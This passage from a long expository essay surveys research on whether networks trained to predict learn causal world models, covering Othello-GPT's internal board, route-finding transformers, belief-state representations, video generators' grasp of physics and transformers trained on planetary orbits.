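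A hidden cause can also be simple but infeasible to infer. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that a next-token predictor is equivalent, to within two bits per sequence, to a compressor that preserves the alphabetical order of its inputs. If secure cryptography is possible, other compressors can do far better than any practical predictor. For example, suppose each file consists of a million digits that a cipher generates from a short key, followed by the key. A compressor can store the key and regenerate the rest. A predictor reads from left to right, so it must predict the digits before it reaches the key. The digits look random to any feasible computation, so no practical network could infer the key that generated them in time.

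The most serious weakness of Sutskever's argument is that a shortcut may predict almost as well as a correct model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that is not full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. The paper also proves that a program that allows exactly the legal moves in every position will get every longer sequence of moves right too, and in that sense has recovered the game. The argument therefore holds for perfect prediction in such games, but a program can come very close to perfection without representing the board. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that even perfect prediction would not determine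 which causal model produced the data.

### Reading a network and editing it

Researchers cannot tell from the loss what a network represents, so they examine its hidden states with probes, as they did with the double pendulum. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, examined language models that work through a problem in internal numbers, called latent thoughts, instead of words. Earlier researchers had found a pattern in one such model that looked like a systematic search, in which the model seemed to consider several paths through a graph at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce it. When they deleted the original model's latent thoughts, its accuracy on the graph problems hardly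 changed, from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent. The latent thoughts did matter on arithmetic problems, where deleting them cut accuracy from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent.

Deleting something and observing the result is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Networks are unusually well suited to interventions because a researcher can set any number inside one to any value, run the rest of the calculation and compare the outputs, whereas astronomers cannot change Jupiter's mass. If a network uses an internal representation of the board to choose its moves in a game, changing one square in that representation should change the moves as the rules require.

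### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Emergent World Representations* on a transformer they called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, and trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next square in the list. The training data did not show the board, the colours of the discs or which squares are neighbours.

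After training, the network's top choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It had not simply memorised games, because a version trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Guessing that every square is empty gives an error rate of 47 per cent. A probe applied to an untrained network had an error rate of about 26 per cent, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. On the trained network, the error rate fell to 1.7 per cent.

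Li and colleagues then adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, and let the network finish its calculation. On average, its predictions contained 0.12 mistakes about which moves were legal on the edited board, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. When the edited board was one that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59, so the network applied the rules correctly even to boards that were absent from its training.

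A simpler kind of probe, which can only take weighted sums of the network's internal numbers, had failed to recover the board, with errors above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probe had been trained to detect the wrong variable. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A simple probe for ownership classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc by adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's activity, which left an average of only 0.10 mistakes. Researchers who probed the double pendulum for familiar quantities could likewise have missed a variable because they had not thought of it.

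The result holds for more than one type of network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

Othello-GPT counts against premise 1 more directly than the programs designed to find physical variables, because nobody designed it to represent the board. The board is a hidden variable that never appears in the data but determines which moves can follow, and the network both found it and used it. But it was easy to find, because the moves determine it exactly. A computer had also chosen the moves at random, much as a clinical trial assigns treatments at random to reveal their effects, so the network did not have to separate the rules from the habits of skilled players.

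### Local rules instead of an algorithm

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes how the network seems to work out the board by combining many rules that each cover a small part of it. A person could replay the game and flip discs after each move, but a transformer with eight layers cannot do this for a game of 60 moves, because each step needs the result of the one before. In one example, if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule sometimes fires when it should not, and later layers then correct the board.

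Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron is. In one layer, the questions accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. Different patterns of discs can make the same move legal. A move to the square H3, for example, may be legal because of a line of discs along a diagonal or along a row. Switching off the neurons for one pattern harmed predictions about that pattern roughly five to ten times as much as predictions about another pattern for the same square.

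The account is incomplete. More than half of the neurons in that layer did not fit a short rule. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* also offers mild evidence against the idea, because one set of rules its author proposed for flipping discs turned out to be wrong. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game, the network often works out the legal moves before it has finished computing the state of the board. By then, most empty squares are likely to be legal, so a cruder method may be enough.

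Othello-GPT's internal board is real even though it is assembled from local rules, since editing it changes the network's moves. But the local rules are evidence against the hope that training a network to predict will lead it to a compact law. An ordinary program can play legal Othello without mistakes using a short set of instructions, while Othello-GPT uses 25 million weights and still makes a few mistakes. One reader of the interim report doubted that a transformer of this size could use a neater method at all. If that is right, the untidiness comes from the architecture, not from learning by prediction.

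### An accurate route-finder with an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues found a more damaging example using taxi records from Manhattan. They generated routes between recorded pickup and dropoff points as lists of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

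By the usual measures, all three networks had learned the layout of the city. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible, and probes could usually identify the current intersection from their hidden states. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. If two partial routes have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations should be possible after both. In another test, they sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one, as a closed road might require, and checked whether the network still completed a valid route.

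| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read correctly by probe | Score for recognising the same place | Valid routes with 10% of turns overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

Overriding a turn is an intervention. On the shortest routes, a car's position is correlated with its destination in ways that a wrong turn breaks, and the networks trained on these routes had relied on those correlations. Probes correctly identified the car's location from the networks' hidden states more than 90 per cent of the time, so encoding location did not guarantee a usable map.

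The network trained on random wandering still completed 97 per cent of routes when Vafa and colleagues overrode half its turns. But the map they reconstructed from its routes was also incoherent, with streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan, so random slips do not explain the incoherence.

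Othello showed the same contrast. A network trained on random games passed the tests and played almost perfectly when someone else chose some of its moves, while one trained on championship games failed at once. The random data sets were also much larger. They held 20 million games, compared with about 140,000 championship games, and 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million shortest routes. Size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the network trained on 31 million routes with traffic did no better than the one trained on 2.9 million. Passing these tests is not conclusive either, since a later experiment that retrained Othello networks on new tasks gave less favourable results.

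### An observer's beliefs inside a transformer

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly, but observations usually leave the hidden state uncertain, and an observer can at best assign each possible state a probability. Shai, Marzen and colleagues asked in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) whether a transformer trained only to predict comes to represent those probabilities.

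Their data came from a hidden Markov process, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. In one example, the machine has three states. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 for each, and then prints a letter. State 1 prints A with probability 0.85, and B or C with probability 0.075 each. States 2 and 3 follow the same pattern, with B the most likely letter in state 2 and C in state 3.

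An observer who knows all this but sees only the letters can keep track of the probability b(i) that the machine is in state i. After each new letter, the probability of state j becomes

b′(j) = P(letter | j) Σᵢ b(i) P(i → j) / N,

where P(i → j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and N is whatever number makes the three new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the state and sees an A. Each state was equally likely, so the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Before the next letter, the machine may move, which lowers the probability of state 1 to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725 and raises the others to 0.11375. If the next letter is B, the three products are

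- 0.7725 × 0.075 = 0.0579 for state 1;
- 0.11375 × 0.85 = 0.0967 for state 2;
- 0.11375 × 0.075 = 0.0085 for state 3.

Dividing them by their sum gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The order of the letters matters, because after B and then A, the probabilities of states 1 and 2 are swapped.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. If we plot the observer's beliefs after every possible sequence of letters, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the letters alone, with no information about the states. They then looked for weighted sums of the 64 numbers in its last layer that would match the observer's probabilities. The resulting points formed the same fractal, which emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the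 sequences, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone had not produced the fractal.

In this process, however, the probabilities of the next letter determine the observer's beliefs, so a network that represented only its next prediction would show the same fractal. Shai and colleagues also tested a process that avoids this problem. It generates two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. After the first bit, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. A network that kept only what it needed for the next prediction could discard the first bit, but then it could not predict the third. Training on one step at a time led the network to keep information about later steps. Distances between the observer's beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances inside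 the network, while differences in the next prediction accounted for only 31 per cent.

They acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network used the beliefs, and that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same data. They expect a network to represent the smallest description that predicts as well as possible, which need not match the real mechanism. In the earlier example of the two lights, models A and B make the same predictions as long as nobody touches a switch. A belief state is therefore a hidden variable for prediction, and interpreting it as a cause requires further assumptions.

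### From toy processes to language models

Later experiments narrowed some of these gaps. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains the shapes inside transformers as the result of belief updating within the limits of what the architecture can compute. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes into single symbols, so nothing in the data showed there were five. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes only 10, and the trained network used about 10. When the processes were made to depend on one another, the network still began by treating them as separate, although this made its predictions worse. This inductive bias towards separate parts could help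 a network find real causes, but it leads to errors when the parts interact.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extended the approach to two processes that respond to each other, and found that beliefs about each could be read separately from a transformer. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used ordinary-looking prose instead of strings of letters. A hidden variable with eight possible values influenced the content of the text, and a language model trained on it tracked a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs about the variable.

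Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, went furthest by testing six existing language models without retraining them. They gave each model 20,000 letters from a hidden process, most often one they had invented, so the model had to work out both the process and its current state from those letters. Across 40 processes, probes recovered between 83 and 99 per cent of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs. When the researchers replaced the relevant part of a network's activity with the correct belief, its predictions stayed about as good as before, but inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. The models therefore use something close to the observer's beliefs, at least for simple processes that they already predict well.

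Each new case still needs such tests. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes language models trained to infer a traveller's preferences from their choice of flights. Probes could recover a model's beliefs about those preferences, but could not by themselves show whether the beliefs affected its recommendations.

### Causal parrots

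Unlike images from a camera pointed at the sky, a language model's training data already contain other people's causal knowledge, as Pearl noted. Internet text includes reports that Cavendish moved his lead balls and the rod swung, that a new drug did no better than a placebo, and that somebody fixed a program by changing one line. A model trained on this text learns passively, but much of the text describes interventions, so the limits on inference from observation alone do not directly apply to the model.

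In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it has learned correlations between causal facts in its training text and repeats them without having a causal model of the things they describe. For example, the sentence "altitude affects temperature" states a causal fact, but it is also a string of words that tends to appear near certain other words.

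A model that learns about causes by reading may do more than repeat what it read, although the objection does explain how it could answer familiar questions without understanding them. Most physicists learned the value of G from a book, and we think they do more than recite it because they can apply it to a planet the book never mentioned. The useful test is whether a model can draw causal conclusions that nobody has written down.

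Zhijing Jin and colleagues (2023) built such a test in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* They labeled variables with letters, told the models which ones were correlated and under which conditions, and asked which causal claims followed. The 17 models they tried performed close to chance. Some improved greatly with extra training on such problems, but failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions, as a system that only repeats its training text would. Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar (2025) found that newer models trained to reason step by step did much better on the same problems. Recitation is even less help in the simulated worlds of Wiemann and colleagues, because their laws of physics appear in no textbook, yet the strongest model passed in about half of them.

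### Learning to experiment without experimenting

A passive learner might also learn how to discover causes. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a network to imitate recordings of an expert in an artificial environment, where a few variables affected one another in ways that changed between episodes. The expert first changed the variables to see what each one did, then used what it found to reach a goal. The network was trained only on these recordings, but it could act in the environment at test time.

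The network experimented as the expert had, and used causal links that had never occurred in its training data. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model trained only to predict the next word could apply such strategies to new cases if its prompt contained a few examples of experimentation with explanations and reasoning. This is consistent with the theorems about observation, because the network learned from passive data how to find causes, and its own experiments at test time supplied the information that the data lacked.

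Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing therefore limits a model most if it can never act. A chatbot that can run programs, search for documents or ask a doctor for another test can act and learn from the results, as Lampinen's network did.

### Models trained by acting

Current language models also go beyond passive learning during training. In 2023, as Sutskever explained to Patel, companies were already using people's judgements to train a reward function, a program that scores answers, and then using its scores to train the model further. Companies now also reward models for programs that pass their tests and for correct answers that a computer can check. A model that changes a line of code, runs the program and reads the error message has performed an intervention and observed its effect.

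On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed it with further computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof counts against the forecast by Chomsky and colleagues that the predictions of machine learning systems would "always be superficial and dubious". A proof that had eluded mathematicians for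 167 years is not superficial, and these checks leave little room to call it dubious.

The proof is much weaker evidence about what passive prediction can achieve. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude's training also combined prediction with rewards, so the result doesn't show how far prediction alone would have got. Proving a theorem is also a matter of deduction, which even Zahavy expects AI to master, whereas an astronomer who works out Jupiter's mass from its moons has to infer something unseen from observations.

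## What networks trained on video learn about physics, 2024 to 2026

Text and game records consist of symbols that people chose. A network trained on video receives only pixels, much like one trained on photographs of the night sky. How much it can learn depends partly on how much information the pixels contain. Two writers have debated how much a reasoner with almost unlimited computing power could learn from pixels, using a falling apple as their example.

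### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a story about a civilisation of Einsteins that receives pictures from another universe, each encoded in about four million flickers of starlight. After a few pictures, its physicists have worked out much of that universe's physics. They have to revise their laws substantially after the third picture, which is the first to reveal accelerations, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

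Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". The ideal reasoner in his essay starts with every hypothesis a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones and discards those the data rule out. The equations of general relativity are short, and the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it.

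titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The reply attacks a stronger claim, that the reasoner would think Newton's law of gravity likely after three frames, and acknowledges that Yudkowsky may not have meant this.

At 30 frames a second, a falling apple moves 1.1 centimetres farther between the second and third frames than between the first and second. The reasoner can measure this difference in pixels and infer that the apple is accelerating. But constant acceleration fits any three positions, so the reasoner needs a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant.

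A longer video would still not reveal why the apple falls. As titotal points out, the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert the same force on everything, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them. A reasoner who explains the fall by the attraction of masses has to suppose that something outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. A webcam also could not show that gravity follows an inverse-square law, because gravity strengthens by only three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre.

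Two apples in the same video would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which would even seem to be evidence against Newton's law of gravitation. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard.

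Yudkowsky is right that a reasoner may need very little data to think of a theory, which is the step that Zahavy denies generative AI can take. Einstein started from the fact that a falling apple looks the same on Earth as in an accelerating spaceship. But titotal is right that even a more intelligent reasoner could not identify the correct theory from the frames. Different footage would make this possible. titotal makes an exception for videos that happen to have astronomical data in the background, and a camera that records Jupiter's moons for years provides such data.

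### Simulated balls under familiar and new conditions

Real networks can train on plenty of video frames but have a limited ability to search for theories. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on simulated videos of coloured balls that moved at a constant speed, collided or fell along a curved path. Like OpenAI's Sora, these generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains. Each received the first three frames, enough to work out how fast the balls were moving, and had to produce the rest.

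The researchers then measured the speed of the balls in the generated videos and compared it with the correct speed. In the simplest case, a single ball crosses the screen at a constant speed, between 1 and 4 units in the training videos. A network with 310 million weights, trained on three million videos, had an average error of 0.012 for new balls within the training range. Measuring the speed from a perfect video gives an error of 0.010. For balls with sizes or speeds outside the training range, the network's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a medium-sized network, it was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after three million.

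These networks had therefore not learned the law of inertia, by which a ball keeps its speed. In another experiment, the training videos contained only very slow and very fast balls. When a network received three frames of a ball at a medium speed, the ball tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled one from the training videos. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap between slow and fast, the networks mostly predicted the motion at speeds within the gap correctly.

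Networks did better when the new cases recombined familiar parts. Each simulated scene contained a red ball and four other objects, which fell and knocked into one another. The four objects were chosen from eight types, such as jars, bars and sticks, giving 70 possible combinations. The researchers trained on up to 60 of these, kept ten for testing, and had people judge whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

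| Weights in the network | Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The improvement is large, but a network could achieve it without learning a general law. Even the six combinations in the smallest set included every pair of object types, so the network could have learned how each pair behaves and combined those behaviors, much as Othello-GPT combines local rules.

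To find out how the networks matched new cases to old ones, Kang and colleagues trained them on videos in which two properties always went together. For example, every red object was a ball and every blue object was a square. They then gave the networks the opening frames of a video showing a red square. In all 1,400 tests of this kind, the object kept its colour and changed its shape immediately after the opening frames, so a red square became a red ball. Similar tests of other pairs of properties showed that the networks were most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, speed and then shape.

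Colour has no effect on how these balls move, so a physicist would rank it last. The rules "red things are balls" and "things keep their shape" fitted every training video equally well, but the networks' inductive bias favoured the first. The training data also left more than one rule possible in the experiments on speed, because videos of balls moving at 1 to 4 units can't establish what happens at 6. People expect the same law to hold because it is the simplest extension, but these networks lacked that bias.

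Confounding cannot explain the failures. The simulator set the sizes and speeds independently, as an experimenter would, so the videos contained enough information to determine the effect of each within the familiar range. The networks failed to give the right answer when the speed was set outside that range, as a causal model of the balls would have to do.

But the experiments show little about whether networks represent hidden variables. All the balls had the same density, so a ball's mass followed from its visible size, and a network could predict collisions from sizes and speeds without representing mass separately. A test for mass would need balls that look identical but differ in density. The network would be given a video of two balls colliding, from which the ratio of their masses can be calculated by Mach's definition, and would then have to predict a different collision between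 the same balls.

### Real experiments and realistic video

Commercial video generators learn from far more varied footage. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested eight versions of these generators on films of real experiments. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, covers 66 set-ups, including a row of falling dominoes interrupted by a rubber duck. Three cameras filmed each experiment twice. A generator receives either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a written description of the scene, and must produce the next five seconds. The score depends on whether things move in the right places, at the right times and by the right amount, and on how closely the pixels match the real film. The researchers set the agreement between the two real films of an experiment at 100, because even these never match exactly.

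The best generator, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Some of its videos were convincing, such as one of paint smearing on glass. Others showed impossible events. In a video from another generator, Runway Gen 3, every frame looked realistic on its own, but when a burning match touched water, a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it.

To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts video, to pick out the generated video from a pair. It was right only 55.6 per cent of the time for OpenAI's Sora, when guessing would give 50, yet Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0. Realism and physics were not significantly correlated across the eight generators, but with so few generators only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been significant, so a weaker link may exist. Sora's physics score was low partly because its videos often cut to a different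 view, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a physics error.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, later found faults in the benchmark. More than a third of the written descriptions were unclear or wrong, and some of the reference films contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After correcting these faults and changing the scoring formula, they tested six newer generators, which scored between about 25 and 35 out of 100. Rewriting the descriptions to suit each generator raised the score of Sora 2, the successor to Sora, from 15.7 to 26.5. But a single set of Sora 2 videos from October 2025 had scored 40.6 with the old descriptions, so the same product did much worse in April 2026. A score therefore depends on the wording of the request and when the videos were made, as well as on what the generator has learned about physics.

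Some of the Physics-IQ experiments involve mass. In these, a kettlebell dropped on a pillow sinks in, while a sheet of paper does not. A generator that gets both right may be distinguishing heavy things from light ones, or it may only have learned that things that look like kettlebells leave dents. Physics-IQ cannot separate these possibilities because it does not include a hollow kettlebell, which would look heavy but be light.

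Written instructions also make it harder to tell what a video generator has learned about physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the network has learned how objects move, or just because the text says it falls. *PhyWorldBench*, another recent test, includes a category of "Anti-Physics" requests for events that break the laws of physics. A generator that shows an apple falling upwards on request is following instructions well, but it needs a causal model to work out what else would change.

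### Surprise at impossible events

Generating every pixel may be an unnecessarily hard way to show knowledge of physics. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video, but not their pixels. Its encoder turns pieces of video into lists of numbers, and another part predicts the numbers that the encoder would give for the hidden pieces. Because the encoder is also learned, it can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves.

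The test borrows a method from research on babies, who look longer at events that violate their expectations. The researchers gave V-JEPA the start of a video, had it predict the numbers for the following frames, and then ran the encoder on the real frames to get the actual numbers. Surprise is the average difference between the two. The videos came in matched pairs, one possible and one impossible, in which an object might vanish behind a screen or change its shape. V-JEPA passed if the surprise was higher for the impossible video.

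V-JEPA passed on 98 per cent of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simulated videos, but scored only in the sixties on two other sets. A network trained to predict pixels, with surprise measured as the error in its predictions, scored much closer to chance. So did language models that accept video, which had to answer in words. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only a week of video did better than chance.

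An object behind a screen isn't in the pixels, but it affects what appears when the screen moves away, so its position is a hidden variable in the sense used here. V-JEPA's success suggests that a network can learn to track such a variable from passive video. But the object's position was visible a moment earlier, unlike mass, which is never visible. A network could also pass the test if it had learned only that objects persist and keep their shape, and nothing about what makes them move.

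### Inside the video networks

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activity of each layer of V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos. Probes on the early layers were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. Accuracy rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output.

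The largest version of VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in missing pixels, showed a similar rise, though smaller versions did not do so reliably. This qualifies the earlier comparison between the two ways of learning, because a pixel predictor can contain information about which events are possible even if its prediction errors do not show it. But Joseph and colleagues trained their probes on labelled examples of possible and impossible videos, while the surprise test needs no labels.

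They also made simulated videos of a single ball to find out where the networks represent its motion. Probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through. A program that simulates physics would combine speed and direction into a velocity and use it for every task. The networks seem to be organised differently, since the numbers that carry direction overlapped with those that separate possible from impossible videos no more than chance would predict.

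Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks lack a compact set of physical variables that they reuse. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the impossible videos involve objects that vanish, change shape or suddenly reverse course. A program that represented velocity perfectly could detect that a rolling ball had turned into a cone without using the ball's direction of motion.

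Both abilities depend on passing information between nearby parts of the video. In a transformer, components called attention heads pass information between parts of the video. In the layers where direction first becomes readable, some heads concentrate on parts that are close together in space and time. When the researchers blocked this short-range exchange across time, accuracy on the impossible videos fell from 78.3 to 51.9 per cent. When they blocked it across both space and time in another test, the share of variation in direction that a probe could recover fell from 97 to 14 per cent. Neither change had much effect on how well the network recognised objects in still photographs.

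The direction of motion stored in the network was hard to change. Adjusting the activity along the line found by one probe left the direction more than 80 degrees from the target. Adjusting it along dozens of independent lines together brought the error below half a degree. But the researchers measured these errors from the probes' readings. In Othello-GPT, editing the network's internal board changed the moves it predicted. A comparable test would have to show that V-JEPA 2 predicts a ball rolling in the new direction after the edit.

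Speed and direction are also visible, since anyone can calculate them from the ball's position in successive frames. Joseph and colleagues say their study does not cover contact between objects or the inference of forces, where mass would matter.

### Masses and forces in realistic scenes

Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *NewtPhys*, tested for these quantities directly, though in models that interpret images and video rather than generate them. They placed 109 scanned household objects in 3D reconstructions of 53 real places and used a physics simulator to make the objects fall and collide. The resulting videos look fairly realistic, and the simulator records each object's mass, stiffness and density and the forces on it. From about 11,000 of these videos, they produced 141,000 four-option multiple-choice questions.

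Fifty-six models that accept images and text, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, answered the questions. They named an object's material correctly 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On questions about numerical properties such as density, their accuracy was between 23.6 and 34.0 per cent. The models were therefore better at recognising what an object appears to be made of than at estimating the quantities that determine how it moves.

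A model may score low on mass because the video doesn't contain the information needed to determine it. A full suitcase and an empty one look alike and fall at the same rate, so a video of them falling can't reveal which is heavier, though a video of them colliding could. Cavada and colleagues included many collisions, but they also found signs that some models were not using the video. When they covered up the object in question, 12 of the 31 models tested did better. These models seem to have relied on what they learned about such objects from text during training, which can help them guess the mass of a board game but not measure it.

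Some questions were about what would have happened if an object had been larger or in a different place. The models answered these about as well as ordinary questions, or slightly better, but did worse on questions about gravity ten times weaker than the Earth's. Moving an object is an intervention, so correct answers are some evidence of causal knowledge. But many such questions are about whether two objects would collide, and a model can often answer that from their positions alone.

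In a separate experiment, Cavada and colleagues attached small decoders, which work like probes, to ten networks trained on images and left the networks unchanged. They trained the decoders to estimate the direction and strength of gravity on each object, using only videos with Earth's gravity, 9.81 m/s². They then tested the decoders with gravity ranging from 0.98 to 20 m/s². The decoders still got the direction right about as often, as expected, since the direction hadn't changed. But the error in the strength roughly doubled for six of the ten networks and rose for the rest.

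This is a clear failure under new conditions, but its cause is uncertain. Gravity never varied in the decoders' training, so they could do well by always giving the same strength. SciNet similarly left its pendulum's mass out of its middle layer because the mass never changed. The strength of gravity is also hard to identify from video, because a slow fall may mean weak gravity or a large scene far from the camera. This is why film-makers can make a collapsing model building look full-sized by showing it in slow motion. To find out whether the networks themselves represent the strength of gravity, researchers would have to train the decoders on several strengths, with objects of known size, and then test them on a strength not used in training.

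## Transformers trained on planetary orbits, 2025 to 2026

In most of the video experiments, researchers could not separate what a network knew about mass from what it knew about appearances. A planet in a table of positions has no appearance, so orbits avoid this difficulty. They are also the example that Chomsky and colleagues chose. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict orbits and then tested whether it had moved from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's. (A foundation model is a network that engineers train once on a large body of data and then adapt to many tasks.)

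The researchers simulated ten million solar systems. Each had one star, with between half and five times the Sun's mass, and up to ten planets, each with at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another because it is small. The researchers recorded the positions of the star and the planets every week in half of the systems and every six months in the others, and wrote them out as one long sequence.

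A standard transformer predicts items from a fixed vocabulary, so Vafa and colleagues cut each axis of the map into 7,000 bins and trained the network to predict the bins of the next position. Each bin was 0.014 astronomical units (AU) wide, where one AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. The network had 109 million weights and received no velocities, masses or forces.

The transformer's forecasts for planetary systems outside its training data accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which the planet does not move, and 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

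### The inductive bias probe

Good forecasts are compatible with many internal models, so Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network learns something new. In an article from their university, MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, one researcher explains that a network that had learned about the world should be able to adapt to any task in it. Their method, the inductive bias probe, has four steps:

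1. Choose the hidden state that the correct model would use, such as the board in Othello, or the positions, velocities and masses in a solar system.
2. Invent a task whose answers depend only on that state.
3. Retrain a copy of the network on a few examples of the task, and record its answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat this for many tasks, and check whether the network gives matching answers to inputs with the same state and different answers to inputs with different states.

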